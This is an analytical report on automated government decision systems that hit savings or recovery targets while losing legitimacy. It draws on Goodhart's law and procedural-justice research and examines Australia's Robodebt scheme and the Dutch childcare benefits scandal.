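# Automated government systems that meet their targets and lose public legitimacy

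## What agencies count, and what legitimacy is

Public agencies in many countries use software to decide who receives a benefit, who owes money back and which tax returns need a second look. The European Commission defines automated decision-making as a process in which machines make decisions without human involvement. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials usually keep some part in the process. Most systems follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. Governments adopt them for speed, cost and consistency, and citizens can gain too, since claiming online spares them a queue. Yet some of these systems have met their targets and still lost public legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to them, and at times whole electorates, stopped accepting the decisions as fair.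 Parviainen and colleagues cite a count of over 60 automated decision projects that governments in Australia, New Zealand, North America and Europe cancelled or paused because the projects failed to recognise people's differing circumstances and rights.

An invented case shows how a bad decision can still score well. Ana cleans hotel rooms on irregular shifts and receives a flat monthly supplement for people who earn less than a set limit. The law counts wages in the month a person earns them. Her employer pays her February wages late, so the payroll file the agency receives shows two months' pay in March and none in February. The agency's software flags the March total as over the limit and sends her a demand for 300 euros the same day. The letter gives an amount and a deadline but no calculation. Ana spends three hours on the phone over two evenings, learns that an objection requires payslips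 she no longer has, and pays the 300 euros.

For that quarter the agency's managers can report one file reviewed, one case closed within a day, 300 euros recovered and no appeal. Every entry is accurate, but the entries would be the same if Ana had hidden a second job, so nobody can tell from them that she owed nothing. They also leave out her three hours and her decision not to apply again next winter. If that decision appears in the accounts at all, it will be as a saving.

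### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective is the quantity that designers build a system to increase, or that ministers pay or instruct an agency to increase. A proxy measure is a countable stand-in for what people want. Ana's agency wants to correct overpayments and counts the money it recovers. In her case the proxy rose by 300 euros, although the agency corrected no overpayment.

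The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the general problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He meant it as a throwaway line based on limited observation, according to the first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the familiar wording in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

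Most retellings of Goodhart's law are about people who game a target someone else set. Goodhart's account also covers the authorities, who have an incentive to show that they met their target and may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation, to claim success. This part fits benefit agencies better, because Ana gamed nothing and the agency itself decides which mismatches to treat as debts and how hard it is to object, then counts the result.

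Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a metric that helps to improve a system up to a point, beyond which further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first outcome a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, and the second a strong one, where it does damage. The measure can be written as M = G + D, where G is the goal and D is the discrepancy between the two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the outcome depends on the tail of D, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur.

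The reason is easiest to see in an agency that ranks its files by apparent overpayment and pursues the largest. If errors in the payroll data never exceed a few euros, the files at the top are still mostly real overpayments. If a few errors run to thousands, those errors rise to the top, and the harder the agency selects on M the more of them it collects. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the simplifying assumption that G and D are independent. Where both have light tails, dependence made no difference to the kind of effect. Where only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, they constructed an example in which over-optimisation occurs at a rate inversely proportional to the heaviness of the tail. An agency that counts only money recovered never measures D, so it cannot know which of these situations it is in. (Related formal work deals with goals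 that an objective omits altogether.)

Software makes the pursuit of a measure more literal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes that training a deep learning model means improving a numerical cost function, so the measure is the target by definition. Ana's agency pursued its measure without deep learning, using only a rule, a payroll file and a quarterly figure.

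### Perceived and normative legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people under it have faith in its authority, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this descriptive concept with a normative one. Perceived legitimacy, which follows Weber's concept, is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they should accept its decisions. An authority has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, whatever people believe.

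Philosophers disagree about what confers the right. John Rawls asks whether the state can justify its use of coercive power. Joseph Raz asks whether people would probably act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they followed the authority than if they judged for themselves. Ana already has a reason to repay money that was never hers. On Raz's test, the agency has authority over her in this matter if its letters are generally a better guide to what she owes than her own calculations. The agency could pass this test despite one wrong letter, but not with a high rate of them. Rawls also treated legitimacy as a weaker requirement than justice, so on his view a stingy benefit law could be unjust to Ana and still legitimate.

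Small changes to Ana's case show how these ideas differ. If she and everyone else who receives such a letter assume that the computer must be right, the agency has full perceived legitimacy even though it has no right to collect the debts. This can happen. Parviainen and colleagues cite research in which people facing procedures they couldn't understand made up for their lack of power and knowledge by trusting the authorities without good reason.

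Legality is also different from legitimacy. If parliament changes the law so that wages count in the month when the employer pays them, Ana's debt becomes lawful. Claimants may still think, perhaps rightly, that it is wrong to charge a cleaner for her employer's late payment.

Trust is an expectation about how an agency will behave. Ana can photocopy every letter because she expects the agency to make mistakes, and still accept that it is entitled to set her supplement. The political scientist Russell Hardin considered distrust the proper attitude towards a government that performs poorly, so a fall in trust may only mean that people have noticed poor performance.

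Satisfaction concerns the result. If the software had paid Ana 300 euros too much, she might have enjoyed the money without thinking any better of the agency. Tom Tyler, Kenneth Rasinski and Kathleen McGraw found in 1985 that perceived fairness of outcomes accounted for almost twice as much of the variation in people's satisfaction with those outcomes as perceived fairness of procedures did. Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind concluded from a review of such studies that attitudes to institutions are more closely tied to procedure.

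Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thought Weber's influence on the subject was "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, he argued, social scientists cannot adequately explain why people withdraw their acceptance at one time and not another, and the powerful seem to need only good public relations. In his account, power is legitimate because it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate. He set out three levels of legitimacy. The holders of power must follow established rules. Beliefs shared by the powerful and the subordinate must support those rules. The subordinate must also express consent through actions that their society understands as consent, such as voting or entering into an agreement. Breaching the rules makes power illegitimate, while rules that shared beliefs no longer support leave it with what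 Beetham calls a legitimacy deficit.

His example was the British electoral system. Its results had diverged from the share of votes cast, in a society that believed in representation, and its legitimacy had weakened before the public acknowledged it. Ana's agency fails at the first level, because the law counts wages when she earns them. The agency also can't treat her payment as consent, because people pay a demand with a deadline for many reasons. Those counted under "no appeal" in the quarterly figures may have accepted the decision, or they may have been exhausted or afraid.

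A study of public agencies needs to ask people whether they believe an authority is legitimate, although Beetham argued that this is redundant once an observer has answered his three questions. Whether people claim benefits, comply or vote a government out depends on what they believe, even when they are mistaken, and a state can keep order with less violence and intimidation if its subjects regard its authority as valid. Beetham's test is still useful because it can find weaknesses in legitimacy from law and public evidence before people protest, when a survey might still show that they are content.

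### Procedural justice and the value of a hearing

Much of the evidence on why people accept decisions they dislike comes from the psychology of procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision. This fairness includes a chance to speak, neutral rules, respectful treatment and reasons that people can trust. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded the field in the 1970s with studies of legal disputes. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, summarise the pair's central distinction between process control, which is how far people may present evidence before the decision, and decision control, which is their influence over the decision itself. Ana had neither kind of control. *Procedure*, by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Walker and Thibaut, discusses procedures for allocating government benefits and holds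 that in a democracy one can identify acceptable ones only after considering how participants perceive them.

In 1980, the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal widened the criteria. He proposed that a fair procedure is consistent across people, suppresses bias, uses accurate information, allows bad decisions to be corrected, represents the concerns of those affected and respects ordinary ethical standards. Automation can do well on some of these and badly on others. Ana's agency is consistent because it treats every late pay packet the same way, but it handles all of them incorrectly.

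Researchers disagreed about why a hearing matters. On the instrumental view, which goes back to Thibaut and Walker, people want to speak because it helps them get a correct or favourable result. Lind and Tyler argued in 1988 that people also take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group, so they value a respectful hearing even when it doesn't change the result. If people valued hearings only for their results, a sufficiently accurate program could replace the hearing without reducing legitimacy.

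Lind and two colleagues tested part of this in 1983, in *Decision control and process control effect procedural fairness*. They placed 119 students in an apparent conflict with other participants and varied how much each could influence the content of the hearing (process control), whether the decision was binding and whether it went the student's way. Students judged the procedures with high process control fairer whether or not the decision was binding. That counts against the idea that people want a say in the hearing only when they cannot reject the outcome. The students may still have valued process control because they hoped to influence the outcome, but a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley came closer to ruling this out. Some participants could give their opinion only after the experimenter had fixed their work target. They rated the procedure fairer than participants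 with no say did, though less fair than those who spoke beforehand. By 2000, *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* treated both mechanisms as established, and its two laboratory studies found that the motivation to speak varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. Both sides were therefore partly right, and making accurate decisions is not enough to replace a hearing.

Which procedure people will accept also depends on the kind of dispute. Thibaut and Walker argued in 1978 that scientific disputes call for a procedure aimed at truth, with an official in control of the evidence, and that legal cases call for one aimed at justice, with the parties largely in control. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested this on members of the public and found that they divided legal cases between the two aims. They saw "whodunit" cases as mainly about truth,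 and cases that compare someone's conduct with a reasonable person's as mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal when its procedure matched the dispute. Sevier studied courts, and benefit offices may differ, but the finding suggests that Ana would mostly want somebody to look up which month she earned her wages. If the agency had accused her of reporting them carelessly, she would have had more need to tell her side.

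Some legal theorists defend the hearing without appealing to psychology. They argue that an authority may not bind people without notice and a chance to take part, even people who would not mind. Administrative law in most democracies contains a version of this principle, a duty to give reasons for consequential decisions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) connects the duty to what this report calls contestability, a person's practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. The paper also warns that a readable rule is not enough, because people can understand a rule without understanding how it interacts with real data. In Ana's case, the income limit was easy to understand, but the fault was in a payroll file that she never saw.

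### Administrative burden and local optima

Contesting a decision takes time and nerve, and so does making a claim. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burden of dealing with the state into three parts. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs come from forms, documents and repeat applications. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and loss of autonomy. Ana faced all three in two evenings. She had to work out what the letter meant, she needed payslips, and she had to plead with a stranger over money she did not owe.

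Such burdens affect take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit. Moynihan and colleagues report surveys on the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage supplement, in which 43% of eligible people did not know of the programme and 33% wrongly believed that they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority increased take-up by 41% among people who had not claimed at first. These figures are more than a decade old, but *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) still concludes that these frictions can substantially limit eligible people's access. Small obstacles can have large effects because people favour the present over the future and tend to stay in their current situation. An applicant may therefore give up over a two-page form that the official who designed it considers minor and defensible.

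Burdens are not bad in themselves, because a programme for people on low incomes has to tell who is eligible, and somebody has to do that work. Moynihan and colleagues argue that politicians often choose how to divide it between the state and the citizen, and that this choice can look like a technical fix. Automation can shift the work in either direction. An agency that already holds reliable wage records can use them to spare claimants the paperwork, but Ana's agency used its records to raise a debt against her and left her to disprove it.

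A system can be locally optimal in the sense that it is best by one agency's score over one period, but not necessarily best for the public or the state as a whole. Suppose an official could have settled Ana's case with a twenty-minute call to her employer. Skipping the call saved the agency twenty minutes and brought in 300 euros. Ana lost three hours and the same 300 euros, and if a court later orders repayment with interest in thousands of such cases, the treasury will lose more than the agency gained. The quarter's figures leave out Ana's losses and any later repayments, so a manager who had insisted on the call would have reported a worse result.

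## Robodebt in Australia, judged by savings

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government sent debt notices to several hundred thousand people under a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt. The scheme compared tax records with benefit records to recover money from people who had earned more than they reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

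### From a year's pay to a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, had matched tax and benefit data for years before Robodebt. When the two did not match, an officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that did not resolve the difference, ask the employer for detailed pay records. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which describes what replaced these checks.

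Software compared the annual pay that an employer had declared to the tax office with the income the person had reported to the department each fortnight. If the two differed, the department sent the person a letter telling them to explain online. If the person didn't reply, agreed with the employer's figure or gave an explanation that the department rejected, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average in each one. The department treated any difference as a debt and could add a 10% penalty. It took repayments out of current benefits, seized tax refunds and passed unpaid debts to private collectors.

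The Social Security Act bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no work. Suppose, to simplify the rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$100 in that fortnight. Dan, a casual warehouse worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December and claims nothing. From January to June the warehouse has no shifts, so he truthfully reports zero earnings for 13 fortnights and receives A$500 each time.

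Dan's employer tells the tax office that he earned A$26,000 in the financial year, which runs from July to June. That averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. By this calculation, Dan received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department adds the penalty and demands A$6,435, although Dan owes nothing.

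If the employer had given the dates of Dan's shifts, the software would have averaged his pay over the 13 fortnights in which he claimed nothing and found no debt. But employers had to give only the financial year. A colleague who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported zero from January would have the same tax record as Dan, but really would owe A$5,850. The department could distinguish the two only by using fortnightly pay records, which it had stopped requesting from employers.

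Replying might not have saved Dan. People who logged on and confirmed their annual pay, which was often correct, were not warned that the department would then average it. Moynihan adds in *Robodebt* that clicking "Next" at the bottom of a long page counted as admitting the overpayment. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, yet the letters asked about pay from up to five years earlier. The debt notices contained no calculation. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged pay against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

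### The savings target

In its May 2015 budget, the government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years, which officers working at the old rate would have needed 43 years to review. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. According to Information Age, the purpose of the automation was to reach a weekly volume on that scale.

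Later budgets extended the scheme to more tax years and raised the expected savings. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) gives the totals for 2014-15 to 2021-22. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the scheme delivered an estimated A$406 million. It cost A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and unwind, which left a net loss of A$565 million.

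The forecast treated mismatches as money owed, but the Commission objected that a mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment. It also said that officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files from each year and had probably found most of the money. Robodebt therefore applied the old method, without its checks, to the files that officers had passed over. The plan also depended on needing fewer staff, but the online platform failed so badly that the department had to hire temporary workers to handle enquiries.

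In a case study of the scheme, Donald Moynihan, whose work on administrative burden appears above, and four co-authors write that officials measured its success by gross savings, which exclude the cost of collecting the money, rather than by accuracy or efficiency. They attribute this to a "clawback logic", the imperative to demand back whatever the state believes it has paid out by mistake, at the expense of other values. That fits the priorities of the people in charge, but it can't be the whole explanation. The officers who had earlier reviewed 20,000 files a year were also clawing money back, yet they contacted recipients and employers before raising a debt. The budget later committed the department to raising more debts than it could have checked this way.

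The department's measures revealed little about whether debts were accurate. About 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But people who didn't reply could also be given debts, so the 80% would have included false debts like Dan's. In February 2017 the department relaunched the scheme with a manual step before averaging, and after that about 48% of people who received a first letter ended up with no debt. The comparison is rough because the two versions dealt with different people, but it suggests that even limited checking could remove many debts.

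Robodebt met its target only while the department measured it by the number of letters sent and debts raised. Ministers could present it as a success in its first months because the refunds, extra staff and lawsuits came later.

### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came before the scheme existed. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Department of Human Services found in its own analysis that year that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the way the department assessed income would not change.

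A pilot followed in May and June 2015, with 1,000 recipients and then 1,600. About 60% did not respond, far more than was assumed in the budget. Because not responding led to averaging, averaging would be routine. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a senior manager decided not to send it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not collect enough information to calculate a debt properly. A year later, she wrote directly to the head of the department.

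By December 2016 newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister about averaging. The mothers of two young men later told the Commission that the men had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. By July 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two suicides where the families considered the scheme a factor, but the Commission found that he still did not order a comprehensive review.

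Some recipients appealed, and several won. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, held that averaging alone was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging in other cases. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the ruling. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department paid for the draft but never had it finalised. By then the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had nearly finished a critical report. The Commission found that the head of Human Services had decided not to receive it.

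So the scheme lacked neither complaints nor people who won their cases. Each win corrected one debt and left the rule in place.

### The ruling, the bill and the number of people

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaged data was not an adequate basis for deciding that she owed a debt. In November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

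The government then refunded about A$746 million to 381,000 people and cancelled debts that others had not yet paid. It also settled a class action and paid out A$112 million in 2022. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than A$300 from the settlement, and one in four got less than A$50. The lawyers for the class appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, including attempts by officials to mislead investigations.

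The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost above A$2.4 billion, close to the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. If SBS calculated it this way, most of the total is money the government never had a right to. Adding the second settlement to the Commission's net loss gives a narrower figure of about A$1.1 billion.

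Official counts of the people affected range from 381,000 to 526,000, partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers only people who had paid and received refunds. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'* gives 416,000 people with unlawful debts, including those who never paid. The department's *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records two higher numbers, both given when the Royal Commission reported. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, cited 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court and "tens of thousands of others". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave 526,000, but linked it to the same A$1.76 billion. The court's number is the safer count of people with unlawful debts, and the 526,000 may include a wider group. The 866,857 in the original plan counted mismatches, and one person could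 have several.

### Whether Australians lost trust

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme had "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system" (quoted by the Australian Academy of the Humanities). The New Daily (2022) reported testimony from an advocate, Catherine Boyle, whose client feared losing her job when the pandemic began. The client refused to apply to Centrelink because she no longer trusted it and was afraid of another debt, and her refusal, like Ana's, would have looked like a saving.

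Such testimony is good evidence that a false debt can keep people from claiming help they may be entitled to. It can't show how many people reacted this way, because an inquiry hears mostly from people harmed by a scheme and their advocates. Moynihan's case study documents stress, confusion and people selling their cars, but it doesn't measure a change in trust either.

In the Australian Public Service Commission's 2025 national survey, however, 62% of people agreed that they could trust Australian public services and 12% disagreed. Trust had risen for the first time since the pandemic and matched its pandemic peak. Both peaks came after the government had abandoned averaging, and the second came two years after the Royal Commission's report had put the scandal back in the news.

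These results are compatible with the testimony. Australia has roughly 20 million adults, so if all 526,000 people in the largest count had stopped trusting public services, the national figure would have dropped by less than three percentage points. The survey question also covers public services in general, and a person may trust most of them and still avoid Centrelink. When the Public Service Commission asked people why their trust had risen, they mostly described their own dealings with agencies, such as shorter waits and more helpful staff. One woman said she trusted services more than she had a year earlier, when she'd had a bad experience with Centrelink. If trust depends on personal experience, it could collapse among people with false debts and rise among everyone else.

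The survey is evidence against the larger claim that Robodebt did lasting and widespread damage to Australians' trust in their public services. Trust might have been even higher without the scheme, but a national percentage can't show that. A survey of benefit recipients before and after the letters would be a much better test.

The May 2022 election is weak evidence of how the public judged Robodebt, because people vote on many issues at once. Voters removed the government that had introduced the scheme and chose an opposition that had promised a Royal Commission. Moynihan considers the scandal a political burden on the outgoing party and compares it with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down a government, but he doesn't estimate how many votes Robodebt changed.

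Normative legitimacy does not depend on any of these figures. The department failed Beetham's test of following established rules because it had no legal authority for debts based only on averaging.

### What officials said, and what they knew

Averaging was the usual outcome, as the pilot had indicated it would be, although officials defended it as a last resort used only when people failed to supply their own figures. The defence also fails in law, because a person's silence is not evidence of what they earned in a given fortnight. The department's chief lawyer argued in 2018 that officials could rely on the best evidence available, but the Commission answered that the evidence must be capable of supporting the decision.

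Ministers and officials also insisted that nothing had changed, which was partly true. Officers had averaged incomes before Robodebt, and the Commission accepted that this was legitimate where other evidence showed that earnings were regular. But officers had rarely used averaging, and usually with the recipient's agreement. Two of the officials who developed the idea had misread a section of the Act as allowing wider use of averaging. Neither was a lawyer, and the Commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage that the method was unlawful.

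The scheme's most influential public defence was an April 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. He concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his finding for years. But officials at Social Services had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, and then told him, falsely, that the scheme had changed since lawyers wrote it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison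 for failing to make sure that the scheme was lawful, but that kind of negligence does not count as corrupt conduct.

In some years officials did not measure the scheme's legitimacy, and in others they knew of the problem and ignored it. Before the launch, they avoided finding out how recipients would experience the scheme. They consulted no welfare groups, did not test the screens with users and never properly evaluated the pilot. Some already knew about the legal advice and the inaccurate calculations, so they knew less about how people would react than about whether the debts were sound.

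From December 2016, ignorance of the scheme's effects explains little of how officials acted, because complaints were straining the department's complaints system and officials followed the press closely. They treated the loss of perceived legitimacy as a publicity problem. The Commission found that Tudge made the website easier to use partly to save face. He also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. His department repeated its standard lines to journalists without checking whether they were accurate. In 2017 many officials were reading about the consequences every day, although Justice Jonathan Beach, who approved the 2026 settlement, described officials as "insulated and detached" from them.

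The department would therefore have learned little new from a survey of recipients in 2017. A survey could have been useful in 2015 if a bad result could have stopped the letters. The Commission found that stopping was never an option because of the focus on savings and numbers. A poor score for fairness would probably have been handled the same way as the pilot brief.

Many of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this by giving information to people outside the agency. Departments would attach legal advice to their Cabinet proposals and document the assumptions behind promised savings. People subject to automated decisions would get a plain-language explanation and a clear route to review. Agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Robodebt's averaging rule was simple enough for such an expert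 to work through a case like Dan's by hand.

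## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its compensation scheme

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many of them to repay all the benefits they had received, sometimes over a tiny mistake. Marriages broke up, families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (van Nispen, 2024), which presented a parliamentary inquiry's findings, quotes a mother who had received a demand for €125,000. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

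Robodebt's false debts came mostly from one averaging rule. The Dutch debts had several causes, and a computer model was only one of them.

### How officials chose parents to investigate

Dutch childcare benefit is paid as an advance. Parents estimate their hours and costs, the benefits agency pays on that estimate, and it settles the final amount after the year ends. The award continues into the next year unless someone stops it, so a change that a parent forgets to report can turn into a debt much later. The agency, which was then part of the tax authority, used three methods to select files for checking.

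Most checks began with a routine comparison of the childcare provider's annual statement with the parent's figures. If the provider sent no statement, or the figures differed too much, the agency posted a standard letter asking the parent for the statement. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary (junior minister) in charge of compensating parents, says the agency sent an average of about 193,000 such letters and 61,000 reminders a year. She puts the average response rate for 2007 to 2018 at 87%, which implies that roughly 25,000 letters a year went unanswered. When parents did not reply, the agency could cut their benefit or set it to zero.

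The agency also used a risk-selection model to score applications so that officials could examine the riskiest ones by hand. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and officials received no reasons for its scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, not citizenship, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

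A high score led only to an inspection, but inspecting one group more often can leave it with more debts even when both groups are equally honest. Suppose officials inspect 10% of Dutch applicants and 20% of foreign ones, and one in five files in each group contains a mistake. They will find mistakes among 2% of all Dutch applicants and 4% of all foreign ones. Anyone who counts only the mistakes found could take this as proof that the model was right to treat foreigners as riskier.

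Fraud teams selected other parents without the model. In 2013 Dutch newspapers reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to register and claim benefits. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that the press had exaggerated the story, and that the uproar was one reason the tax authority became more aggressive towards foreign claimants. A team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, looked for "facilitators", such as childminding agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. Officials then stopped benefits for such an agency's clients as a group. The tax authority later admitted that it had scrutinised 11,000 people more closely because they had dual nationality.

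The government expected the extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself through the benefits that officials stopped or recovered. As with Robodebt, money recovered became a proxy, in this case for the amount of fraud caught.

### From a small error to full repayment

Officials could recover so much from honest parents because of how the agency interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the agency held that they had no right to any benefit for that year.

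A hypothetical mother, Leyla, has childcare costs of €10,000 a year. The benefit covers €9,000 and she must pay the other €1,000, but she has receipts for only €900 of that, so she can account for 99% of the cost. A proportionate rule would let her keep 99% of the benefit, or €8,910, and repay €90. Under the agency's rule, she would owe the full €9,000. After five such years, she would owe €45,000. If an official also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, the agency would refuse her a payment plan.

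This rule made the proxy even less informative, because a missing €100 receipt brought in as much money as an invented childcare contract. An agency that counted recoveries therefore had little reason to distinguish the two.

### Model, law, officials and courts

A parliamentary committee investigated in 2020 what ministers and senior officials had known. Its chairman concluded in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (van Dam, 2020) that they had had several opportunities since the benefit's introduction to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The tax publisher Nextens summarised the committee's verdict as a failure by the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority. The second inquiry, reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), examined why the scandal had happened. It found that members of parliament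 had voted for bad laws and not tried to repair them, and that politicians and journalists had pushed each other towards harsher policy.

The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, even after its disastrous consequences had become known. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the agency could set a proportionate amount under the existing law. The law's wording was therefore not solely to blame, because the agency had chosen the harshest available reading and the court had approved it. The court apologised in 2021.

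In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the agency and now the state secretary, advised in a memo that the agency had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice.

Neither inquiry divided the blame into shares, but Leyla's case gives a rough idea. If the agency had picked files at random, the model could not have discriminated, but Leyla would still owe €9,000 once an official opened her file. If it had kept the model and applied a proportionate rule, she would owe €90. The model helped to decide who suffered, while the all-or-nothing rule decided how much. The CAF investigations show that officials could also single out parents without it. "Algorithm scandal" is therefore a poor name for the affair, although discrimination by the model would have been wrong even if every debt had been small. (Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer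 model for its own welfare checks.)

### Did the Dutch lose trust?

The most direct evidence that the scandal damaged trust comes from a survey of 1,448 adults on 1 and 2 March 2021, six weeks after the cabinet resigned. Kanne and Driessen (2021) report in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* that 71% of respondents said the benefits scandal had negatively affected their trust in government, compared with 51% for gas extraction in Groningen, which had caused earthquakes and a long dispute over repairs, and 36% for the handling of the pandemic. When asked which of the three issues they held most against the government, 49% chose the benefits scandal and 18% blamed the government equally for all three.

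The survey is good evidence that the scandal angered people well beyond those with debts. It is weaker evidence of a change in trust, because people cannot easily tell what has changed their own opinions, and a question like this encourages them to express disapproval. In the same survey, trust rose over the period in which the scandal became public. The share of respondents who trusted ministers went from 45% in February 2018 to 49% in March 2021, and the share who trusted members of parliament went from 43% to 49%.

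A later survey by the Netherlands Institute for Social Research also suggests that people misjudge what drives their trust in government. Geurkink and van Noije (2024), in *Ervaren overheidsfunctioneren als verklaring voor groepsverschillen in vertrouwen*, report that 88% of people called openness about mistakes important in an ideal government. Yet people's ratings of the government's openness did not help predict their trust once the researchers accounted for other ratings. The best predictors were ratings of its expertise and of how carefully it weighed different groups' interests. The ratings overlap, so openness may still matter indirectly.

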